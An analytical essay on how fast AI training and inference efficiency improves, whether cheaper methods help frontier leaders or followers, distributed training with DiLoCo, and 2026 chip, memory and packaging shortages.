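The simpler method is to pick a level of performance and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. If one model reaches a score with 10²⁵ FLOP and another reaches it a year later with 10²⁴, efficiency has improved tenfold. MIRI did this for many levels of performance and found a median improvement of 16 times a year and a weighted average of 60 times a year.

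Only a few models determine the estimated rate of improvement at each level of performance, so one unusual model can distort it. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. xAI may have used more compute than it needed, but treating the gap as a month of progress would imply that efficiency improves about 240 million times (5¹²) a year. At one level of performance, MIRI's data gave a rate of 30,000 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used the same method only to check its main result, and got rates from 2 to 400 times a year.

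The other method fits a single equation to many models at once. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, gives the equation behind the threefold estimate:

loss = E + A ÷ (N × q_N)^α + B ÷ (D × q_D)^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its data became. The two q terms describe how efficiently a developer's methods use parameters and data. Ho and his colleagues assumed that both terms grow exponentially over time, and fitted the growth rates and other constants to the published results. In effect, they credited better methods with any improvement that extra parameters and data couldn't explain.

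This assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill objects that they don't, and that the quality of a company's methods may influence how much compute it uses. Suppose ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a test score, and a year of better methods adds 5 points. The year's improvement is then worth √10, or about 3.2, times as much compute. Now suppose the company with ten times the compute also has secret methods that add 5 points. A researcher who doesn't know this attributes all 15 points to compute, and concludes that the year's improvement was worth only 2.2 times as much compute. If that company's methods are instead 5 points worse, the researcher sees only 5 points from the extra compute and estimates that the year's improvement was worth ten times as much compute.

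The bias can therefore be upward or downward. Ho accepts that it could severely undermine his 2024 estimate, because the true growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, might be as little as a ninth of what he found. A threefold yearly gain would then become a gain of about 13%.

Both methods also depend on what developers publish. Training aimed at particular tests can inflate the scores, and companies reveal little about their post-training compute. The main yearly figure Ho found for post-training is Anthropic's informal estimate of 3 times, which the company did not explain.

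### What the experiments found

Estimates of fast efficiency gains are hard to reconcile with how little the models have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3's training about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. But both are Transformers, and Ho doubts that their differences could explain such a large factor.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of the gains by experiment. Ho's 2024 results implied that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its newer parts with older ones, one at a time. These were some of the gains they found from the newer parts:

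- The AdamW optimiser was 1.87 times as efficient as a simpler one.
- A change in how the model keeps its internal numbers within a stable range gave another 1.87 times.
- A newer way of representing the order of tokens gave 1.44 times.
- A newer function inside the feed-forward step gave 1.17 times.

Multiplying such gains together exaggerates their combined effect. When the researchers put back four older parts at once, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the older one, although the separate results implied 3.43 times. The older parts worked better with each other than in an otherwise modern model. In total, the experiments explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations taken from the literature added less than another factor of ten, so most of the 22,000-fold gain remained unexplained.

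Experiments compared LSTMs with modern Transformers at several model sizes. At the smallest scale, where the Transformer's training run took about 10¹⁵ FLOP, an LSTM needed 6.28 times as much compute to reach the same loss. At about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 26 times as much. The switch to Transformers was therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute efficiency gain grows with training compute.

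The researchers fitted a curve to each type of model. Above a floor of 1.9, the Transformer's loss fell in proportion to compute^−0.093 and the LSTM's in proportion to compute^−0.067. These exponents give the growth of the Transformer's advantage:

gain ∝ compute^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ compute^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a better division of compute between parameters and data. The 2020 OpenAI paper that explains the rule of six also recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, the DeepMind researchers who trained the Chinchilla model found that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion.

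Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they treated as the frontier in 2025. At that scale, the total efficiency gain over an LSTM was 21,400-fold. Switching to an early form of Transformer contributed a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of nearly 10, which together account for 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For 2012 to 2023, they estimated a total gain of 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year, which is within about a factor of three of the 22,000-fold gain they had set out to explain.

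The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to more than two million times as much compute. The largest gain they measured was 26-fold. They ran the final experiments in three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, and Ho attributes the small scale to a shortage of compute. Even the extrapolation stops well short of the frontier, since Llama 3.1 405B took 190 times as much compute as the extrapolation's endpoint.

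Small errors in the curves also have a large effect when extrapolated this far. In an appendix, where the central estimate for 2023 is lower, at 3,360 times, the researchers changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. They also warn that few people have tuned LSTMs at large scale, so better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but weak evidence of its size at the frontier.

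### Why a small test can mislead

Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from the Chinchilla correction, assuming that the relationship between loss, parameters and data is the same at every scale. The table compares the gains from this formula with those from a hypothetical data filter, which gives a threefold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP and loses a fifth of its remaining gain with each tenfold increase in compute.

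| Training compute | Gain from the Chinchilla correction | Gain from the invented filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0 times | 3.0 times |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7 times | 1.2 times |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | About 80 times | 0.7 times |

A researcher with only 10¹⁹ FLOP would adopt the filter and see no reason to change how compute is divided. At Llama's scale, the filter would waste compute, and changing how compute is divided would save nearly all of it.

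The benefit of filtering training data may shrink as models and compute grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper claiming that filtering helps small models, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits from carefully chosen text. A large model can learn from more of the available text, and heavy filtering would force its developer to repeat the same text many times. Ho reports that someone who helped train GPT-4.5 described many ideas that looked good at small scale but not at large scale. The Muon optimiser's advantage over a well-tuned AdamW also shrank as models grew.

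The efficiency gain from mixtures of experts may grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two papers that both find an increase. One estimates a gain of 7 times at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ so much that they are little help in working out the size of the gain at the frontier.

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, part of their measured growth also comes from growth in compute. Forethought calculates from the same curves that if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have improved 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold. That is a factor of 1.9 a year instead of 3.5, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the original switch to Transformers.

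The measured rate depends on which older method a researcher uses for comparison. If a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute, and invents nothing new, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs. The growth is zero if the comparison is with ordinary Transformers, because the company's advantage over them stays at 2 times.

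Most forecasts multiply training compute by an efficiency factor that grows separately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In one model, capability depends on the smaller of two numbers: A, the quality of the algorithms, and T, training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 100 without more compute leaves capability at 100, because the smaller number is still 10. The usual formula, A × T, would give 1,000. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should therefore consider lowering the growth rate for efficiency as well.

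*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the case against the usual formula as conclusive. Ho finds it persuasive but incomplete, because it relies heavily on one paper with small experiments. The case also doesn't easily explain why models improved so much in the year before his review, when training compute grew little.

### How much comes from better data

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses the results of Gundlach and colleagues to argue that learning algorithms have improved little since the Transformer. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that their efficiency has grown less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate excludes gains from better data, longer texts, reinforcement learning and hardware optimisation, which he puts in separate categories.

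Byrnes also thinks Dario Amodei's figure of a fourfold yearly gain counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It then buys many more chips, which causes communication delays that reduce the speed to 40% of peak, and engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. But a forecaster who has already assumed the new chips run at 60% would count that gain twice by multiplying by 1.5.

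As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier. He suggests that the reduction might come from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), hardware optimisation (2.5) and better data (8). He chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

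A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six changes, while developers had made more than forty. One of the paper's researchers replied that several of the most important changes, including Muon and reinforcement learning, were outside the study period, which ended in mid-2023. Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain because it lets a small model match a larger one trained without it. This seems right for forecasting what models can do, and it makes 30% a year too low for that purpose.

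Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) goes further, attributing most algorithmic progress to better data. Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2, yet performs far better. He credits a larger dataset that closely matches the skills people test, including synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He admits he offers little detailed evidence. To test this, he proposes training old and new model designs on both old and new data.

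In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website published an experiment of this kind, *pretraining progress is mostly data*. It combined seven published training recipes with seven public datasets, ranging from GPT-2's recipe and a copy of its data in 2019 to a recipe and dataset from 2025. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the researchers tested the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Over the six years, better data raised compute efficiency 12-fold and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold.

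Multiplying these gives a 44-fold gain, but the newest recipe and data together were only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair. That is an improvement of 1.57 times a year, well below most other estimates. The experiment left out synthetic data and was too small to benefit from changes that matter mainly at large scale. Its small models may also have exaggerated the value of data. The researchers add that many better recipes were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small test of efficiency can't measure.

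The commenter who listed the forty changes also found the tenfold gain on the common-sense test HellaSwag, by comparing Google DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two less efficient families of models from 2023. Byrnes replied that Gopher's developers had about twenty times as much text from books. The dispute shows how easily gains from data can be mistaken for gains from algorithms. The more efficient model was also the older one, so the comparison is poor evidence that algorithms improved over time.

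Better data probably explains more of the higher estimates than of the threefold one. The threefold estimate measures loss, and better training data only slightly improves a model's predictions of a fixed collection of text. The higher estimates use test scores, which developers can raise by choosing data that resembles the tests. Even so, *Algorithmic progress in language models* warns that its threefold estimate includes some improvement in data. Ho thinks data and scale dependence both matter a good deal, but he isn't sure that together they fully explain the rates he and others have measured.

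### Many small steps or a few large ones

Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year on average. If the growth comes from many unrelated gains of 10%, about 46 of them will arrive in four years. The expected total is 81-fold, and there is about a two-in-three chance that the actual total will be within a factor of two of that. If the same average comes from tenfold breakthroughs that arrive at random, about one every two years, the next four years are much harder to predict. There is a 15% chance of no breakthrough and a 13% chance of at least four, which would improve efficiency 10,000-fold or more.

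The history of architectures looks more like the second case. Based on curves from Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought reports that the Transformer was already 91 times as efficient as an LSTM at the compute researchers used for it in 2017. That equals about four years of progress at a threefold yearly rate. This figure is also an extrapolation, but a much shorter one than that to 10²³ FLOP. Most of the later changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested were small.

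Data looks more like the first case. Companies can test new datasets one after another and pay for more of what works. Progress should be fairly predictable until good sources run out, and *pretraining progress is mostly data* warns that developers can filter the same web pages only so many times. The paper does not test whether synthetic data could replace them.

A smooth past trend can't show whether efficiency gains came from many small inventions or one large discovery. After a large discovery, efficiency measured against the old method keeps rising as long as compute grows, even if nobody discovers anything else. A forecaster could mistake this rise for a steady supply of small inventions and conclude that the next one will be small too.

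Growth in compute could also make the next unexpected efficiency gain larger. Forethought gives the example of an improvement that would bring a threefold gain if someone found it today, but might bring a hundredfold gain if nobody found it until training runs were much bigger. More compute may also make some ideas worthwhile for the first time, so the number and size of past discoveries become a weaker guide to future ones. But researchers are less likely to overlook an idea as its advantage grows. For example, even a poor version of the Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

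Companies can get some idea of whether a gain will hold at large scale by training models of several sizes and checking whether the gain grows or shrinks. Outsiders see this evidence only if a company publishes it. Magic measured its claimed gain at 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, far above the scale of the experiments described here, but training Llama 3.1 405B took 240 times as much compute.

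## Whether lower costs advance the frontier or help others catch up

A training method that costs a tenth as much advances the frontier only if the leading company spends the savings on a better model. Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on a training run, a smaller rival spends $100 million, and both adopt the method. The rival can now train a model as good as the leader's last one. The leader can train a model that would have cost $10 billion before, or it can train its last model again and keep $900 million.

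*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the rival's gain from lower costs an access effect, because more developers can now reach a given level of performance. It calls the leader's gain a performance effect, because the same budget now buys a better model. Better chips and better methods each produce both effects, so the question of who benefits is the same for a breakthrough in either.

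### Who gains first

Pilz and his colleagues imagine a capability that appears once a model is good enough. As efficiency improves, a large investor gets the capability first, then a company with a moderate budget, then an individual. By the time the individual has it, the large investor has moved far ahead. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. But in 2020 OpenAI had already spent at least $4.6 million on training GPT-3.

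The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. The first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage. Leaders have raised their budgets faster than everyone else, and they keep many of their discoveries secret. OpenAI published the architecture and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Some leaders also have their own chips, which they can use earlier and more cheaply than outside customers. The third assumption overstates the leaders' advantage, because some companies let anyone download their models and others sell access.

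Pilz and colleagues also describe cases where leaders gain little. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a more efficient method could only help others reach the same ceiling. Leaders gain more in direct competition, such as trading or a court case, where a slightly better model may win most of the rewards.

Who benefits most from a method also depends on how its gain changes with scale. The Chinchilla correction, for example, saves more compute as training runs grow, so it would help a leader far more than a small developer. A data filter that works only on small models would favour small developers. Distillation also mostly helps followers, because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

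An outsider's discovery can temporarily change this order. If Magic really has made pre-training fifty times more efficient and keeps the method secret, it could match a leader that spends fifty times as much on pre-training. Once the method leaks or someone else rediscovers it, the leader can use it with a much larger budget.

### Falling prices for existing capabilities

The best data on the access effect cover the price of using models, which is easier to observe than the cost of training them. Epoch AI's *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026) tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score on each of five benchmarks. Hindustan Times reports that this price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell by 50–52% a quarter on mathematics problems and by 39–43% on game-like puzzles.

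Prices fall fastest just after a capability first appears. They initially fall about 66% a quarter, which would be a 75-fold drop if it lasted a year. After two years the decline slows to 32% a quarter, or less than fivefold a year. One explanation Epoch AI offers is that the first company with a new capability can charge more until competitors arrive. If so, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profits rather than better technology.

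The measurements also have gaps. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, the main comparison with other technologies uses models that score at least 81.25% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The price data begin in 2023, and Epoch AI extrapolated the earlier years. Developers train models to do well on popular benchmarks, so a cheap model may match an older one on the test but do worse on other work.

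In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer. The number of tokens matters because newer models often write long chains of reasoning, so the price of a token can fall much faster than the price of an answer. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of token prices had found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year.

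The researchers then tried to separate technical progress from profit margins. Many companies can run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so competition should keep its price close to cost. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year for all models and 4.6-fold for open-weight ones. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, the open-weight figure is 3.2-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. That is close to the threefold yearly gain many forecasters assume for training, but it measures the cost of running models, which smaller models reduce even when they take more compute to train.

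Leaders can also produce the cheaper models themselves. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* gives later prices of $0.20 and $1.20 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which are 92% lower. Latent Space reports that the two models have the same score on Artificial Analysis' index at their highest settings. Customers could now buy the older capability for much less, but no other company had caught up with OpenAI.

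### The rising cost of the frontier

A fixed benchmark score gets cheaper to reach over time, but *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on mathematics and software tests. On the mathematics test, a model that cost ten cents to run could match a one-dollar model from about three months earlier.

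Spending on development has risen too. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 its annual rate was almost $40 billion. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate the growth in research spending. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model at several billion dollars and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much.

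Developers of open-weight models have nevertheless stayed close behind. *The Price of Progress* cites estimates that they lag the frontier by a few months to a year. In November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium prices on GPQA Diamond, while closed models had most of the highest scores. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Kimi K3's results at its launch in July 2026 suggest a lag of months. The gap may be larger on work that benchmarks don't cover.

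A simple calculation gives a similar lag. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A developer with equally good methods and a tenth of the leaders' compute would then be about ten months behind. If the leaders alone discovered a method ten times as efficient, the lag would double to about 20 months. If everyone got the method at once, the developer would match the leaders' previous models immediately, but once the leaders had trained new models with it, the lag would return to ten months.

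### The argument that small budgets will catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will shrink even if their budgets keep growing much faster than everyone else's. Their argument depends on diminishing returns. They use a version of the Chinchilla scaling law, which relates loss to compute:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 ÷ (effective compute)^0.155

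The 1.7 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above that level, so the absolute improvement gets smaller each time.

In the model, two developers start with $1,000 each, and a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold for both. One developer keeps spending $1,000, while the leader's budget grows about 3.6-fold a year. The table shows the results.

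| Years from the start | Leader's budget | Loss above 1.7 on $1,000 | Loss above 1.7 for the leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years and then narrows. Since a $1,000 run was state of the art in about 2017, the tenth year is 2027. The timing depends heavily on the scaling law. With the exponent from OpenAI's 2020 study, the gap would keep widening for about ten years.

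The small developer also falls further behind in time as the gap in loss narrows. On the same assumptions, it takes 19 years to reach the loss that the leader reaches in 10, and 29 years to reach the loss that the leader reaches in 15. The model therefore predicts that the difference between the two developers' AI models will eventually matter less, not that a small developer will soon have today's best AI model.

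Whether that is right depends on how loss translates into useful work. The researchers fitted a curve relating loss to scores on the knowledge test MMLU and found that the gap in scores also grows and then shrinks. But when a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer. A model that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 99.9% right look almost the same on a short test, but on a task that requires a hundred correct steps, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%. Companies increasingly want AI agents to do long tasks, so a small gap in loss could remain valuable.

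The researchers also calculated how much text an ideal judge would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. Their formula gives about 13 tokens when the gap between the models is widest and about 80 tokens, or a short paragraph, after 15 years. A human reader would need much more text.

Their data give mixed support. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best ones quickly closed most of the gap with the best models at any price on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But this comparison tests cheap inference rather than cheap training, and large companies can also train models that are cheap to run. When the researchers compared models by size, as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap stayed constant or grew, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

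The most serious objection, which they raise themselves, is that the model assumes everyone is learning to predict the same fixed collection of human text. With reinforcement learning and synthetic data, an AI system can learn skills that the text doesn't contain, and there may be no nearby limit on improvement. Competition is another exception, because a small advantage can decide whether a trading program or a cyberattack beats its opponent. Frontier companies have moved much of their effort into reinforcement learning since 2024, so the model is a weaker guide to their future lead than it would have been at the time of GPT-3.

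### Training from scratch at smaller companies

In November 2026 David Ha, the head of the Japanese start-up Sakana AI, told CNBC that training large general-purpose models from scratch was "getting feasible" for companies like his. He called such models one of the fastest-depreciating assets in history. Sakana, founded in 2023, chose not to spend its first funds on training one. It now plans to release a small version of its own model, Sawara, in 2027 and a larger one later that year, according to More in *Nvidia-backed Sakana AI CEO warns foundation models losing value*.

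Ha expects to train the larger model on a much smaller budget than frontier companies have. He hopes that using AI in research will make the technology 10 or even 100 times more efficient. If efficiency normally triples each year, a tenfold gain would equal about two years of progress and a hundredfold gain about four. But Ha gave no budget, test results or baseline for the efficiency gain, and he has an interest in persuading investors and customers that starting late was wise.

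The weaker part of his claim is easy to believe. Many companies could already afford the $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek V3's final training run, and Sakana raised about $200 million in 2024 alone. That does not show that such a company can reach the frontier, and Ha did not claim that Sawara would. Sakana also uses existing models to improve its own research, so its progress depends partly on the companies it hopes to undercut.

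Lower costs also help very small developers. Nanochat's $73 training run takes about three hours on a single machine with eight H100s, but the model only matches GPT-2.

### Training on scattered computers

Developers without a large data centre could train on chips spread across many places. This is difficult with ordinary training because the chips have to exchange gradients after every step. A model with 72 billion parameters has 144 GB of gradients at 16 bits each, which would take 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

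DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer:

1. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. It trains its copy alone for several hundred steps with an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW.
3. It calculates how far its parameters have moved and sends only those changes.
4. A second optimiser averages the changes from all the sites and updates the shared model. It also carries over part of its earlier updates, which smooths out disagreements between sites.
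5. Each site downloads the new parameters and starts again.

With 500 steps between exchanges, the 19 minutes average out to about 2.3 seconds a step. In DeepMind's experiments, eight groups of chips matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, but the models had at most 400 million parameters. Later methods also compress the changes before sending them.

The largest model trained this way over the internet is probably Covenant-72B, from March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took 80 times as much, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. Training Covenant-72B on H100s rented at $3 an hour would have cost around $1 million, so a company with that budget could have rented chips in one place instead.

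Training across scattered sites doesn't reduce the FLOP a model needs, and in the basic version of DiLoCo each site still has to hold a complete copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1.2 terabytes of memory, or at least six B200s. That excludes home computers unless people find a good way to split the model across slow connections. The method could help volunteers or small companies pool their machines, but it could also help a leading developer that has run out of space or electricity at one site. Google had already trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023.

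### Whether companies spend the savings on more compute

After DeepSeek released R1, some commentators expected AI companies to buy fewer chips. Others cited the Jevons paradox, in which people sometimes use more of a resource when they can use it more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* agrees that spending will probably rise but rejects the paradox as a general rule. More efficient cars, for instance, tend to reduce spending on fuel, while more efficient use of water has often increased total water use.

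The essay argues that the result depends on how easily buyers can replace other things, such as human labour, with AI. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. While AI is a small part of the economy, a simple approximation is:

change in spending = (fall in price)^(elasticity − 1)

If AI becomes ten times cheaper and the price elasticity of demand is 1.3, spending doubles and buyers get 20 times as much AI. If the elasticity is 0.7, spending halves and they get five times as much. Even in the second case, buyers spend a large part of the saving on more AI.

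As computation has become cheaper, American spending on computers has both risen and fallen as a share of GDP. The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, as new uses appeared. Its share of GDP declined after the dot-com crash, even though computation kept getting cheaper, perhaps because most people already had the computers they wanted. Buyers therefore do not always spend the savings on more compute.

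In AI, efficiency and spending have risen together so far. Epoch AI points to a more than thousandfold increase in spending on compute during the deep learning era, and spending has kept growing quickly since the essay appeared in early 2025. Efficiency gains therefore don't have to reduce spending, but they didn't necessarily cause the increase. Companies might have spent just as much without them because they expected large profits from better models.

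A company can also spend less on a final training run and more on other research, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Or it might use the savings to serve more customers, which would raise its demand for chips without producing a better model.

For now, frontier companies have strong reasons to use a cheaper training method to train larger models or train for longer. They are competing closely, and they already own or rent chips that would otherwise be used less. They would have less reason to do this if better models stopped bringing in much more revenue. A method that cut training costs tenfold would then mainly reduce the price of existing capabilities, and a forecast that multiplied the leaders' effective compute by ten would be too high.

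## Limits on how quickly a better chip can spread

A better chip adds little to total computing power until manufacturers have made many copies, because the existing stock of chips is large. By January 2026 that stock had more computing power than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

### From a design to a working data centre

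A new chip goes through five stages before it adds much to that total:

1. Design usually takes about 18 months. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, reports a nine-month development cycle for OpenAI's chip.
2. The manufacturer makes a few trial chips, known as first silicon, and engineers look for faults. This can go quickly. Etched announced its first working chip in June 2026 and shipped a rack in July.
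3. Volume manufacture takes much longer to build up. Broadcom had started shipping Jalapeño by September, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the first production run at the end of 2027, about 18 months after OpenAI announced the chip. For chips already in production, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes about 10 weeks from a finished wafer to a shipped accelerator.
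4. Someone has to install the chips. Epoch AI allows 150 days from a finished roof to a working data centre, for fitting out the building, installing racks and connecting the network. Building a gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years in total, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the range in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* is 1 to 3.6 years.
5. Developers adapt their software. OpenAI had three existing models running on Jalapeño within two months of announcing it. Changing how people train models is slower, and Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to come into wide use.

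The stages overlap, because a company can put up a building while engineers are still designing the chip. Customers also order far ahead. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic agreed to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, which starts to become available in 2027.

If Jalapeño's nine-month design stage ended around its announcement, the chip will take about 27 months to go from the start of design to volume production. At the same pace, a chip whose design began in December 2026 would reach volume production in early 2029, or at the end of 2029 with a normal 18-month design stage.

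### Shortages in 2026

Most AI chips need three scarce inputs: wafers made with the newest processes, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. Output can grow only as fast as the scarcest of these allows. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. It gets dozens of processors from each wafer and mounts them beside stacks of HBM on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a packaging process called CoWoS.

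Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. They could get more wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs, but had almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging and memory.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC has expanded it quickly since then, though more slowly each year. Epoch AI gives these ranges for monthly capacity, with industry projections for the end of 2026:

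| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth over the year, from midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4 times |

The computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If packaging grows only 1.4-fold a year, each packaged wafer has to provide about 1.75 times as much computing power every year to sustain that growth. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in computing power is already slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in large numbers.

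Memory became the tightest constraint during 2025. The three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory have sold almost everything they can make, and Epoch AI reports that the shortage should last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers.

Wafers are also getting scarcer, partly because Nvidia is moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process for Rubin. In April 2026 TSMC was converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, and TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) forecast that supply would stay tight for three years. In October TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026).

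More money can't quickly add chipmaking capacity. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), but Wei says a chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach mass production (Focus Taiwan). TSMC expects some new capacity sooner, with mass production starting at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter of 2027 and at an additional 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2028 (聯合新聞網).

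How much electricity limits a new chip's spread depends on where a company wants to build. American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of the country's power generation, but a single site can still have trouble getting one gigawatt. Better chips haven't reduced total demand for power so far. Leading chips' computation per watt rises about 40% a year, but their computation per dollar rises at roughly the same rate, so each dollar spent on chips still adds about as much demand as before (Epoch AI).

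### Avoiding one shortage and meeting another

An unusual chip design can avoid some of these shortages, but it usually needs more of something else.

| Type of hardware | What it avoids | What limits it instead |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, TPUs, Trainium and Jalapeño | Nothing | HBM, packaging and wafers |
| SRAM chips (Groq, Cerebras) | HBM | Wafers, because SRAM takes up far more silicon per byte |
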